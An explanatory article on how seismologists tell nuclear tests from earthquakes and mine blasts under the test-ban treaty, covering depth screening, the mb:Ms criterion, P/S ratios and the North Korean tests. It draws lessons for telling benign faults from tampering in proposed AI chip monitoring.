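# Telling nuclear tests from earthquakes and mine blasts, and what it teaches about ambiguous anomalies in AI chip monitoring

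## The test ban, its monitoring network and the sorting problem

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. An organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect breaches. Most of the tens of thousands of events that the network records each year are earthquakes, and many of the others are mine and quarry blasts or collapses of old mine workings. Seismologists have to decide, often from recordings made thousands of kilometres away, whether any of these events could have been a nuclear test. Their methods and mistakes are also relevant to monitoring advanced AI chips, which governments and researchers have proposed. Anyone who monitors chips will find signs that could come from a broken part or from deliberate tampering.

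### The treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later. Article I, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), bars state parties from carrying out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and must not encourage or take part in anyone else's. The article sets no minimum size, so even a very small nuclear explosion is a breach.

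The treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it, according to *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a summary by the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO. Nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Most other states have joined. *Joint Statement* (Kosherbayev and Floyd, 2026), by Kazakhstan's foreign minister and the head of the CTBTO, counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications at the end of August 2026, including Tonga's.

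Even so, testing has nearly stopped. Robert Floyd told the General Assembly that states had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, The Korea Times reported. But in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of having already tested, which both deny.

### The monitoring network

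The CTBTO, which is formally still a preparatory commission, has built the network without waiting for the missing ratifications. The plan for this International Monitoring System (IMS) calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, 337 facilities in all. By August 2026 the organisation had certified 308 of them, 293 stations and 15 laboratories, meaning that each had met its technical specifications. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) breaks the stations down by type, as they stood at the end of 2025:

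| Station type | What it records | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground motion, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

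Certified stations do not always work. Technicians did maintenance or support work on more than 130 stations in 2025, and much of the equipment is ageing. All 11 hydroacoustic stations were certified, but the one at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean had an undersea cable that needed repair all year. The network first reached full hydroacoustic coverage in 2026, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

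The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which works out where and when each event happened and publishes the results in bulletins. The data centre passes the data and bulletins to the member states and leaves them to assess whether anyone has broken the treaty.

The clearest proof of a nuclear explosion is radioactive debris. Fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, leaves products that nothing else can make. *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a handbook chapter mostly by data centre staff, explains that analysts can tell the products of an explosion from the releases of power stations and reprocessing plants. A test in the open air would scatter this debris widely, and a test under water would also make a loud signal on the hydrophones. A state that wanted to hide a test would therefore most likely test underground, where the rock may trap the debris.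 The same chapter notes that every nuclear explosion since 1980 has been underground. Seismic waves may therefore be the only evidence in the cases that matter most, at least for the first days.

Expert reviewers have to check that an event happened before anyone can ask what caused it. When several stations record a signal within a short time, software at the data centre groups the signals and infers an event. Because so few stations cover the whole planet, the software sometimes groups unrelated signals into an event that never happened. In the dataset behind *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026), reviewers had rejected more than 58% of the automatically generated events. One clue they use is the absence of a signal at stations that should have detected a real event of that size.

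### How an earthquake differs from an explosion

An earthquake happens on a fault, a fracture where two blocks of rock press against each other. Friction holds the blocks in place while strain builds, sometimes for centuries, until they slip. The slip pushes rock outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others, while an explosion pushes outward in every direction. According to the United States Geological Survey page *How can you tell the difference between an explosion and an earthquake*, a nuclear test releases its energy from a small volume very near the surface. An earthquake typically starts several kilometres down or deeper, and its energy comes from a stretch of fault that can be kilometres long.

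Both kinds of source send out the same types of wave, in different proportions. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and arrive first. S waves move the rock from side to side and travel more slowly. Discover's *How Scientists Detect Nuclear Explosions Around the World* likens them to the wave that runs along a rope when someone shakes one end. Seismologists call P and S waves body waves because they pass through the Earth's interior. Surface waves travel through the outer layers and arrive last.

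An explosion mostly squeezes the rock around it, so its P waves are strong compared with its S waves and surface waves. A slipping fault shears the rock, which produces strong S waves. A measured quantity that tends to differ between explosions and other sources is called a *discriminant*, and the relative strength of two of these wave types is a natural candidate.

Another candidate is the direction in which the ground first moves. Douglas Dreger, a seismologist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained to Eos that an explosion compresses the rock next to it, and that the ground moves up when this compression reaches a station. An earthquake first moves the ground up in some directions and down in others. Dreger's plot of first movements for North Korea's nuclear test of January 2016 showed "up" in every direction. The method works well for a strong event with stations all around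 it. For a weak event, background noise can hide the first small movement, and if only a few stations record the event, they may all lie in directions where an earthquake would also push the ground up.

A perfectly even outward push in uniform rock should produce no S waves, but real explosions do produce them. Kornei (2019), in *Nuclear bomb or earthquake?*, describes the Source Physics Experiment, in which researchers set off buried charges in Nevada partly to find out where those S waves come from and how burial depth and sediment type change the signal. Earthquakes vary at least as much. Explosions and earthquakes therefore differ on average, but a single event can fall in the range where they overlap.

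### Magnitude and yield

Seismologists calculate an event's magnitude, a measure of its size, from the amplitude of its waves, after correcting for distance. The scale is logarithmic. According to Michigan Tech's *How Do We Measure Earthquake Magnitude?*, a magnitude 5 earthquake shakes the ground ten times as strongly as a magnitude 4 and releases about 32 times as much energy. A difference of *d* units corresponds to a factor of 10^*d* in amplitude and roughly 10^(1.5*d*) in energy, so a magnitude 6 earthquake shakes the ground a hundred times as strongly as a magnitude 4 and releases about a thousand times as much energy.

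Seismologists use several magnitude scales because they measure several types of wave. Two of these scales matter for the test ban. Body-wave magnitude (mb) is calculated from short-period P waves, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from long-period surface waves. The same event can have different values on the two scales.

Yield is the energy of the explosion itself, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. Tests typically yield between 2 and 50 kilotonnes, according to USGS, while a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in Afghanistan in May 1998 was equivalent to about 2,000 kilotonnes. Coyne and colleagues warn that converting magnitude to yield depends on many factors, including the geology of the site and the water in the ground. The size of the signal also isn't enough to establish what type of device exploded. North Korea said that its January 2016 device was a hydrogen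 bomb. Brian Stump, a seismologist at Southern Methodist University, told Eos that the test's magnitude of 5.1 was probably too small for one, but that only radioactive samples could confirm the type.

When diplomats negotiated the treaty, they used a 1-kilotonne explosion to illustrate what the network should be able to detect. CTBTO (2026) stated in February 2026 that the IMS can now identify events consistent with a nuclear test down to about 500 tonnes. That is roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, according to Floyd in News Agency of Nigeria's *CTBTO calls for global commitment to end nuclear-ban testing*. The ban has no lower limit, so it also covers smaller explosions that the network cannot be relied on to identify.

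### False alarms and missed violations

Sorting events by a discriminant can produce two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a benign event classified as a breach, and at worst it leads one government to falsely accuse another. A *missed violation* is a breach classified as benign. If explosions and other events have overlapping values on the discriminant, no dividing line can eliminate both kinds of error.

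A made-up example shows how the trade works. Suppose that the discriminant follows a bell curve for earthquakes and another of the same width for explosions, and that the centre of the explosion curve lies three standard deviations higher. (The standard deviation measures how widely the values spread.) An analyst flags every event above some cut *t*, counted in standard deviations from the earthquake average. If Φ(*x*) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

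- the share of earthquakes that raise a false alarm is 1 − Φ(*t*);
- the share of explosions that the analyst misses is Φ(*t* − 3).

Raising the cut, *t*, reduces false alarms but increases misses. At 1.5, halfway between the curves, both error rates are about 7%. To limit false alarms to 1% of earthquakes, an analyst has to set the cut at 2.33, which misses about a quarter of explosions. Lowering it to 0.67 reduces misses to 1% of explosions but causes false alarms on a quarter of earthquakes.

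In a year with 10,000 earthquakes and one secret test, the strict cut would produce 100 false alarms and have a one-in-four chance of missing the test. The lenient cut would almost certainly catch the test, but it would also flag 2,500 earthquakes. Because tests are so rare, nearly every flagged event is an earthquake under either cut, so a flag on its own is very weak evidence of a test.

This gives the data centre a reason to look for events that are not explosions rather than try to identify the explosions. In *screening*, it automatically removes events whose measurements are inconsistent with an explosion. An event that it tests but cannot rule out in this way is "not screened out", which does not mean that the data centre has found it to be an explosion.

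Moving the cut reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, seismologists have to make the curves overlap less, by using a better discriminant, adding a second one that misclassifies different events, or using stations that are closer or have less background noise. In the example, if the centres were four standard deviations apart, each error rate at the halfway cut would fall from about 7% to about 2%.

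A violation can also go undetected when an earthquake's waves overlap those of the blast, in which case no one measures a discriminant. The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) summarises a study of this masking by Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A detector that found a buried 1.7-ton explosion 97% of the time found it only 37% of the time when an earthquake struck within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres. That explosion was several hundred times smaller than the network's detection threshold, which the CTBTO puts at 500 tonnes, so the result is weak evidence about larger tests.

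### Why compare this with AI chips

The proposals for chips similarly aim to check on others at a distance. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and some researchers have suggested international agreements that would require states to account for the chips they hold. The suggested tools include seals that show when someone has opened a case, sensors inside the hardware, and visits by inspectors. But ordinary faults can produce the same signs as tampering. A seal may crack in transit, a sensor may drift as it ages, and a chip may stop reporting because a network cable has failed. Here, a *chip anomaly* means any sign from a monitored chip that could come from either a benign fault or tampering.

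Seismic monitoring is worth studying because people have done it for decades and kept the records. The data centre's archive goes back about 30 years. Cold War tests, 456 of them at the Soviet site of Semipalatinsk alone, gave seismologists explosions whose cause nobody disputes. Events of known cause form a *reference set* for comparison with new events. The record also includes well-documented mistakes, in which capable people suspected an explosion and later evidence pointed elsewhere, and a few cases that are still in dispute. Chip monitoring is too new to have a comparable record.

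The reference set is biased because most of its explosions took place at a handful of established test sites. A government trying to hide a test might choose different rock, a different depth and a much smaller device. Seismologists have had to find out region by region how well a discriminant based on known explosions works in an unfamiliar place.

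## Depth, location and the comparison of body waves with surface waves

An event's depth or location is sometimes enough to rule out a nuclear test. Nobody can place a bomb 50 kilometres underground, and distant hydrophones would record one set off in the open ocean. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* (2000) describes the data centre's early screening, which used depth, offshore location and a comparison of body-wave magnitude (mb) with surface-wave magnitude (Ms). Of these, only the magnitude comparison can help with a shallow event on land. That comparison nearly screened out two nuclear tests, in 2006 and 2009.

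### Depth

To locate an event, software finds the place, depth and starting time that best fit the arrival times of the P waves. Depth is usually the least certain of these. A P wave bound for a distant station leaves the source steeply downwards, so a source a few kilometres deeper would make the wave arrive slightly earlier at every distant station, and a slightly later starting time would cancel the difference. Stations close to the event can pin down the depth, but often there are none. Murphy, Barker and Rodi, in *Improved Focal Depth Determination for Use in Nuclear-Explosion Monitoring*, listed estimating depth with confidence among the unsolved problems of monitoring.

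Echoes from the ground surface give a better measure of depth. Some of the energy travels upwards, reflects off the surface and follows the direct P wave to the station. Seismologists call these echoes depth phases, labelled pP if the energy went up as a P wave and sP if it went up as an S wave. The deeper the source, the longer the echo lags behind. Jepsen and Spiliopoulos, in *Use of Depth Phases in Event Screening*, give lags of 12.9 seconds for pP and 19.0 seconds for sP for a source 50 kilometres down and a station about 2,800 kilometres away. For a bomb a few hundred metres down, the lag is a fraction of a second, so the echo merges with the P wave.

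In the form that the rule had around 2000, the data centre screened out an event if

*D* − 2σ > 10 km, where σ = √(*s*² + *k*²).

Here *D* is the estimated depth and *s* is the error that the location software calculates. The term *k* is zero if depth phases fixed the depth and 20 kilometres if they did not. Experts added it because comparisons with other earthquake catalogues had shown that the calculated errors were too small and that the depths were biased in some regions. Without depth phases, an event must be more than 50 kilometres deep to pass, even if *s* is zero. The 10-kilometre limit already leaves a wide margin, since *Constraining shallow seismic event depth via synthetic modeling for Expert Technical Analysis* puts the greatest reasonable depth for a nuclear test at about 3 kilometres.

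An analyst can mistake another wiggle in the recording for a depth phase. In April 1997 the prototype data centre used eight depth phases to place an earthquake near Vanuatu at a depth of 82 kilometres, while another catalogue listed it at 42 kilometres. Jepsen and Spiliopoulos rechecked the recordings and found that the analyst had marked the depth phases too late. The same mistake could make a shallow nuclear explosion look like a deep earthquake.

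The data centre therefore also required at least three depth phases, each at least twice as strong as the noise, and a lag long enough to mean a depth of more than 50 kilometres. The lag had to grow by at least 1.5 seconds between near and far stations. This last check guards against a tester firing a second charge some seconds after the first so that its P wave looks like an echo. The second charge would lag by the same amount at every station, whereas a real echo's lag grows with distance.

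Only 128 of the 661 events with depth phases in the bulletin for the second half of 1999 met all these conditions. Jepsen and Spiliopoulos also tried another method, which tests whether the strengths of P, pP and sP at several stations fit any possible slip on a fault. It would have screened out 57 of 123 events, compared with 55 under the rules. It also has the advantage of testing whether the supposed echoes really are echoes.

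A shallow depth, by contrast, is not evidence of an explosion, because many earthquakes start within 10 kilometres of the surface. When analysts cannot determine the depth from the data, they often fix it at zero, as they did for North Korea's test of May 2009. A zero in the bulletin may therefore only mean that the depth is unknown. Murphy, Kohl and colleagues knew that the 2009 event was an explosion, but in *Exploitation of the IMS and Other Data for a Comprehensive, Advanced Analysis* they still could not determine its depth from the arrival times. The P waves at distant stations fitted a 2.7-kilotonne explosion at 200 metres and a 4.8-kilotonne explosion at 800 metres equally well.

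### Events at sea

Sound crosses whole oceans with little loss because a layer of water at middle depths traps and guides it. The data centre can screen out an offshore event if a hydrophone with a clear path to it recorded no loud signal. The path must be clear because an island or undersea ridge can block the sound.

The test also depends on knowing that the event was offshore. The data centre draws an ellipse around each estimated location to show its uncertainty. *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), by the National Research Council, explains that a 90% ellipse would contain the true location 90 times out of 100 "if there were no systematic error". The treaty's accuracy goal, an area under 1,000 square kilometres, corresponds to a circle with a radius of about 18 kilometres. *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, by Villagrán,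 Mialle and Graham of the data centre, describes how the centre labels each ellipse as offshore, onshore or mixed. If the ellipse is mixed, a lack of underwater sound proves little, because the event may have happened in a tunnel on land.

### Why earthquakes make stronger surface waves

These checks screen out deep earthquakes and many offshore ones, but not shallow events on land. For those, the data centre compares body-wave magnitude (mb) with surface-wave magnitude (Ms), a test known as mb:Ms. At the same mb, a shallow earthquake usually has a larger Ms than an explosion.

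Seismologists measure mb on P waves with periods of about one second, and the data centre measures Ms on surface waves with periods of 18 to 22 seconds. An explosion releases its energy almost at once from a small volume, which favours rapid vibrations, while a large fault takes seconds to break along kilometres of rock, which favours slow ones. Woods, Kedar and Helmberger (1993) state in *ML:Mo as a Regional Seismic Discriminant* that explosions are much richer in short-period energy than earthquakes.

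Source size explains only part of the difference between earthquakes and explosions. If it were the only cause, the difference should shrink as events get smaller, because a small earthquake breaks a small patch of fault in a fraction of a second. The direction of the motion and the depth also matter. Shearing and squeezing excite surface waves with different efficiency, and Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011), in *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms*, note that deep earthquakes also have a small Ms for their mb, so mb:Ms usually cannot tell them from explosions. The depth test can, at least where the depth is well known.

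Some regions of the Earth's mantle also absorb short-period waves much more than others, so the path to the station can lower mb without changing Ms. Murphy, Kohl and colleagues estimated the yield of the 2009 test from its P waves at 2.7 kilotonnes assuming the absorption typical of the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, and at 5.3 kilotonnes assuming that of Nevada.

The mb:Ms criterion rests on a pattern that seismologists observed first and have only partly explained. In *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015), Neil Selby of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment wrote that its physical basis was still not fully understood. He listed explosive yield, source depth and the absorption of P waves as factors that might control the relationship between mb and Ms. North Korea's nuclear tests had exposed this gap in understanding.

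### The North Korean tests of 2006 and 2009

At the time of those tests, the data centre used a line that Koch, in *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*, gives as

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2.

It screened out an event that lay above this line by more than the measurement error. North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, came close to the line. The second, on 25 May 2009, had an mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 3.6. For an mb of 4.5, the formula puts the line at an Ms of 3.43, so the test was on the earthquake side. It stayed in the bulletin only because of the allowance for measurement error. According to Koch, the treaty organisation's first statements suggested that the event might have a significant earthquake signature and be hard to identify.

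Karl Koch, a seismologist at Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources, re-examined the recordings to see whether there was an error in Ms. The data centre had used 15 stations. Six gave values 0.2 to 0.5 units above the average, seven gave values about as far below, and two were near it. The six stations with high values all lay to the west and north-west of the test. At one of the stations with low values, Koch could find no surface wave above the noise.

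Koch then looked for stations that the data centre had missed and found seven more with readable surface waves. They all lay in the same westerly direction, and all but one gave a value above 3.6. The average for the monitoring network rose to 3.74, and a set of German stations, also to the north-west, averaged about 0.1 units higher. The extra data therefore made the nuclear test look more like an earthquake. Koch (2010) concluded in a conference abstract, *Analysis of Reviewed Event Bulletin reported surface wave magnitudes*, that with these stations the rule of the time "most likely would have" screened out the event. The conclusion in the longer paper is a little more cautious, but 3.74 is still 0.31 above the old line.

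The surface waves were stronger than the P waves would suggest. Using a formula based on earlier tests, Murphy, Kohl and colleagues calculated a yield of 32 kilotonnes for 2009 from Ms, but their best estimate from P waves was 4.6 kilotonnes. The ratio between the 2006 and 2009 yields was about the same with either kind of wave, so whatever raised Ms had affected both tests.

They first considered strain already stored in the surrounding rock. A blast can release this strain, which generates additional surface waves, including sideways-moving ones called Love waves that a pure explosion would not produce. Stations did record Love waves in 2009, but the team calculated that this effect raised the average Ms by only 0.06 units.

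Part of the problem may be the reference set, in which most explosions were larger than North Korea's or took place in softer rock. At Semipalatinsk, which supplied many of them, the released strain often had the opposite effect and weakened the surface waves. The line may therefore have been drawn around explosions whose Ms was unusually low. Murphy, Kohl and colleagues doubted that this and the strain effect in Korea could together explain the whole difference. They left open the possibility of a secondary movement in which rock contracts vertically and stretches in all horizontal directions. This would strengthen the ordinary surface waves but make no Love waves, so the recordings put little limit on its size.

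### The revised line

Selby, Peter Marshall and David Bowers published a revised criterion in 2012. Their main finding, as Anderson and colleagues report it, was that Ms rises one for one with mb among explosions, so the slope of the line should be 1, not 1.25. The sources in Selby, Marshall and Bowers's *Electronic Supplement to mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited* include studies of explosions in Nevada, the Soviet Union, Algeria, the South Pacific, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

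Alvizuri, Kvaerna and Dando (2023), in *Seismic source characterization and screening for three mining events*, quote the current rule from the data centre's manual. The data centre screens out an event if

mb − Ms + 1.96σ < 0.64,

where σ is the standard error of the difference between the two magnitudes. Leaving the error term aside, an event needs an Ms above mb − 0.64 to pass. For small events this is a much stricter demand than before:

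| mb | Ms needed under the old line | Ms needed under the current line |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.80 | 3.36 |
| 4.5 | 3.43 | 3.86 |
| 5.0 | 4.05 | 4.36 |
| 5.5 | 4.68 | 4.86 |
| 6.0 | 5.30 | 5.36 |

The 2009 test now falls on the explosion side of the threshold. With the bulletin's values, mb − Ms is 0.9, well over 0.64, and the error term can only increase it. With Koch's higher Ms, it is 0.76. The German stations alone would give about 0.66, barely above the threshold.

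An event in March 2022 at an apatite mine on Russia's Kola Peninsula shows how the error term works. Its cause was of some interest because it happened near the sites of two Soviet nuclear explosions, from 1972 and 1984. The data centre measured an mb of 4.0 at 18 stations and an Ms of 3.6 at 27. The difference of 0.4 leaves 0.24 for the error term, so σ must be less than about 0.12.

Alvizuri and colleagues give the outcome but no value for σ. A rough one comes from Anderson and Selby (2012), in *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, who put the variance of Ms readings at single stations at 0.1. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) If mb readings scatter as much, then

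- σ = √(0.1/18 + 0.1/27) ≈ 0.10;
- 0.4 + 1.96 × 0.10 ≈ 0.59, which is less than 0.64.

The event passes, and the data centre screened it out. If only three stations had measured each magnitude, σ would have been 0.26 and the total 0.91, and the event would have stayed in the bulletin even with the same magnitudes.

The stricter line also screens out fewer small earthquakes. Consistent with this, Villagrán and colleagues report that the share of events that the data centre tested but could not screen out rose from about 4% in 2009 to 14% in 2012. They do not explain the rise, and the network was also growing, so the new line is only a likely cause.

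### Station noise and model error

Moving the line addressed one problem, but Dale Anderson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, including Selby, argued that the usual calculation of the error was also wrong.

Their test starts from the assumption that the event is an explosion. It then asks how often an explosion with this mb would produce surface waves at least as strong as those recorded. The answer is the p-value. If it is close to zero, the analyst rejects the explosion hypothesis and screens out the event. If it is not, the event stays. Using the slope of 1, they write

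Ms − mb = μ + model error + station noise,

where μ is the average of Ms − mb for explosions. Station noise is whatever disturbs the reading at one station and not at the others, such as wind, traffic or a poor instrument. It averages out as stations are added. Model error comes from things that the formulas get wrong about the event as a whole: the rock around the source, say, or an inaccurate depth. It shifts the readings at all the stations together, and averaging leaves it untouched. If τ² is the variance of the model error, σ² that of the noise at one station, and *n* the number of stations, the standard error of the average is

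√(τ² + σ²/*n*).

Anderson and Selby applied this to the 2009 test with an explosion average of −1.4, a τ² of 0.15 and a σ² of 0.1. Their data came from 27 stations and gave an mb of 4.62 and an Ms of 3.687, so Ms − mb was −0.933. That is 0.467 above the explosion average. Whether 0.467 is a lot depends entirely on the standard error:

| Treatment of the model error | Standard error | Distance from the explosion average | p-value |
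|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.061 | 7.7 standard errors | practically 0 |
| Averaged over 27 stations, as if it were noise | 0.096 | 4.9 standard errors | under 0.000001 |
| Kept at full size | 0.392 | 1.2 standard errors | 0.12 |

Even with the improved slope, the usual standard error gave a p-value of zero and so led to rejecting the explosion hypothesis for a real nuclear test. With the model error at full size, about one explosion in eight would have surface waves this strong, so the event stays in the bulletin, though that doesn't by itself mean it was an explosion. Adding stations would hardly change that result, since the standard error would still be 0.387 with a thousand of them. The usual formula gives a smaller standard error with every added station, which is wrong when, as Koch found, the extra stations all lie in one direction and share a bias.

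The same numbers also give the constant in the data centre's rule. The explosion average of mb − Ms is 1.4, and 1.4 − 1.96 × √0.15 is 0.64. The match may not be a coincidence, since Selby worked on both. About one explosion in 40 would cross the line if stations measured its magnitudes perfectly, and the rule's error term makes a crossing less likely.

In the 2011 paper, Anderson and colleagues estimated the two variances from 59 Soviet, Chinese and French nuclear tests and 129 earthquakes and mining events, all between 1964 and 2000. They drew 5,000 random samples from these records and, to be cautious, proposed using a value near the top of the resulting range. They left the 2009 test out of the calibration, so it was a fair trial of the method, and they got a p-value of 0.15, close to the later 0.12. But the method assumes that the old explosions are representative of new ones. It also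 treats the model error as independent for each event, while Selby notes that all three of North Korea's tests up to 2013 had a high Ms. The error seems to repeat at one site, so a government that happened to test in such a place would have the same advantage every time.

### Small events and stray waves

All of this assumes that the measured surface waves came from the event being studied. The data centre matches surface waves to events automatically. It forms an event from P waves, predicts when the surface waves should reach each station, and then checks whether waves of different frequencies arrive in the expected order, since the speed of a surface wave depends on its frequency. Condon, Keeble and Selby (2022), in *Towards Assessing the Quality of Surface Waves in the Reviewed Event Bulletin*, found cases in which waves from another event, sometimes on the other side of the world, had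 passed this check.

One was a small earthquake in Iran in August 2019. Three stations gave it Ms values of 2.7, 2.9 and 4.1, averaging 3.2. The 4.1 came from an earthquake in Chile seven minutes earlier, which the data centre had not listed because it had detected no P waves from it. Without that station the average falls to 2.8. For an event at Leighton Buzzard, in England, all four surface-wave readings probably belonged to an event in Tonga.

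Such mistakes mostly raise Ms, because the stray waves tend to come from a larger event shortly before. An extra 0.4 units, as in the Iranian case, could cause a small explosion to be classed as an earthquake. Condon and colleagues did not establish how common the problem is.

More often, a small event has no usable surface waves. By Anderson and Selby's figures, an average explosion with an mb of 4.0 would have an Ms of about 2.6. Its surface waves would be a tenth as high as those of the Kola event, which had the same mb, and at most stations they would be too weak to detect above the background noise. The surface waves of small earthquakes are also hard to detect, though less so. In August 2021 an event at a limestone mine in Tennessee also had an mb of 4.0, but only two stations measured its mb and none measured its Ms. The data centre filed it under "insufficient data".

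That label is common at the low end of the magnitude range. Villagrán and colleagues found that it applied to 38% of events with an mb between 3.5 and 4, and that the share fell from 20% to 2% as magnitudes rose above 4. The data centre does not screen events below 3.5. A missing Ms can never remove an event from the bulletin, because the rule requires strong surface waves to exclude an explosion. The test is therefore cautious, but it gives analysts no information about many small events.

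Woods and colleagues proposed in 1993 to use recordings from regional stations, which are close enough to measure the long-period waves of small events. These stations also record high-frequency P and S waves that fade out over longer distances. Murphy, Kohl and colleagues found that the mb:Ms results for two North Korean tests were inconclusive, but the ratio of high-frequency P waves to a type of S wave identified both unambiguously as explosions.

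## The ratio of P waves to S waves at regional distances

The P/S ratio is the amplitude of an event's P waves divided by that of its S waves in a given frequency band. It is usually higher for explosions, and it identified North Korean tests that mb:Ms could not. In 1982 the United States exploded a 138-kilotonne nuclear device, Atrisco, in Nevada, and in 1992 an earthquake of the same magnitude, 5.7, struck nearby. A station in Utah about 300 kilometres away recorded both. Walter, Dodge and colleagues (2018) compared the two recordings at 4 to 8 hertz (vibrations per second) in *Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes*. The earthquake recording had a strong S wave, and the explosion recording had none.

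Stations at regional distances, up to about 2,000 kilometres, record two main P waves and two main S waves. Pn and Sn travel through the top of the mantle, and Pg and Lg travel through the crust. Studies of North Korea mostly divide Pn or Pg by Lg.

### Why real explosions make S waves

An ideal explosion in uniform rock pushes equally hard in every direction, so each piece of rock can only move straight away from the centre or straight back, by an amount that depends on its distance. S waves need sideways motion, so the explosion produces none. Mathematically, the displacement **u** is the gradient of a potential that depends only on time and distance from the centre, so its curl, ∇ × **u**, is zero. The curl measures local twisting, which occurs in S waves but not in P waves.

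Real rock is cracked and uneven. A blast can make blocks slide along existing cracks, called joints, and this sliding shears the rock much as a small earthquake would. When a P wave or a surface wave meets an irregularity near the source, some of its energy can also convert to S waves. Walter and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory summarise early results from the Source Physics Experiment, the series of buried charges in Nevada. In hard rock, sliding on joints produced the high-frequency S waves, while scattering and conversion produced most of the low-frequency ones.

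If scattering makes S waves less efficiently at high frequencies, that would help explain why the P/S ratio works much better above about 2 hertz than below it. Recordings of North Korea's tests show the same pattern. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017) reports that at KSRS, a group of sensors in South Korea, the tests' Lg waves were visible at low frequencies and practically disappeared at high ones. But nobody can yet reliably calculate the strength of an explosion's S waves from its size, depth and surroundings, so seismologists have to find the boundary between explosions and earthquakes from recordings of past events.

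### Measuring the ratio

In *Location and Identification of Seismic Events around North Korean Nuclear Test Site*, Kim, Schaff and Richards (2018) detail the procedure for 13 small events that followed North Korea's test of September 2017. They first used each wave's speed to choose a time window for it. At a Russian station 399 kilometres away, Pg waves travelling at 5.8 kilometres per second should arrive about 69 seconds after the event, and Lg waves at 3.3 kilometres per second after about 121 seconds.

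They then measured the amplitudes at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 hertz. An earlier study of a smaller event, the disputed one of 12 May 2010, had stopped at 9 hertz, but these events were larger and stood out from the noise at 10. A modern seismometer records motion in three directions, and the team combined them:

P/S = √(*P*_Z² + *P*_R²) / √(*S*_Z² + *S*_R² + *S*_T²).

Z is the vertical direction, R the horizontal direction along the line to the source, and T the horizontal direction perpendicular to it. P waves move the rock along their path, so T appears only in the S term. Analysts usually take the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, which is 0 when the two waves are equally strong.

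Background noise in the S window makes an explosion look more like an earthquake, and noise in the P window makes an earthquake look more like an explosion. Many studies therefore discard recordings in which the signal is not clearly stronger than the noise.

The ratio also changes as the waves travel, because P and S waves lose energy at different rates. The Livermore team corrected for distance, and also for magnitude because larger events have a different mix of frequencies. They left out events whose waves crossed beneath the Sea of Japan, where oceanic crust can block Lg. An earthquake with a blocked Lg wave would have a high P/S ratio for reasons unrelated to its source.

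The ground under each station affects the signals it records, so it helps to measure old and new events at the same station. Kim and colleagues relied on MDJ, a station in north-eastern China 369 kilometres from the test site, because its archive goes back to the late 1980s. Most other stations in the area are too new to have recorded enough events of known cause. The reference set was 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions within about 200 kilometres of the test site.

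### Drawing the boundary

An analyst who measures the ratio at several frequencies can combine the values with a *linear discriminant function*, which multiplies each ratio by a weight and adds the results to a constant. The analyst classifies the event as an explosion if the sum is positive and as an earthquake if it is negative.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that we measure the logarithm of the P-to-S ratio at 2 and 8 hertz. In both groups, the values at each frequency scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the scatter at the two frequencies has a correlation of 0.8. Such a correlation is plausible because a path that weakens S waves at 2 hertz will probably weaken them at 8 hertz too.

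| | Ratio at 2 Hz | Ratio at 8 Hz | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average earthquake | −0.2 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| Average explosion | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| New event | 0.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

The averages differ by 0.2 at 2 hertz and by 0.6 at 8 hertz. To get each weight, the analyst takes the difference at that frequency and subtracts 0.8 times the difference at the other:

- for 2 hertz, 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.28;
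- for 8 hertz, 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.44.

Only their proportion matters, so −7 and 11 will do. A constant of 0.4 puts zero halfway between the two averages, and the function is

*D* = 0.4 − 7*r*₂ + 11*r*₈.

Judged by its 8-hertz ratio alone, the new event would count as an explosion, because its value of 0.0 is above the halfway point of −0.1. But its 2-hertz ratio is also high, above even the explosion average. Both ratios are 0.4 above the earthquake average, as they would be for an ordinary earthquake recorded along a path that weakens S waves. The function gives −1.0, which classifies the event as an earthquake.

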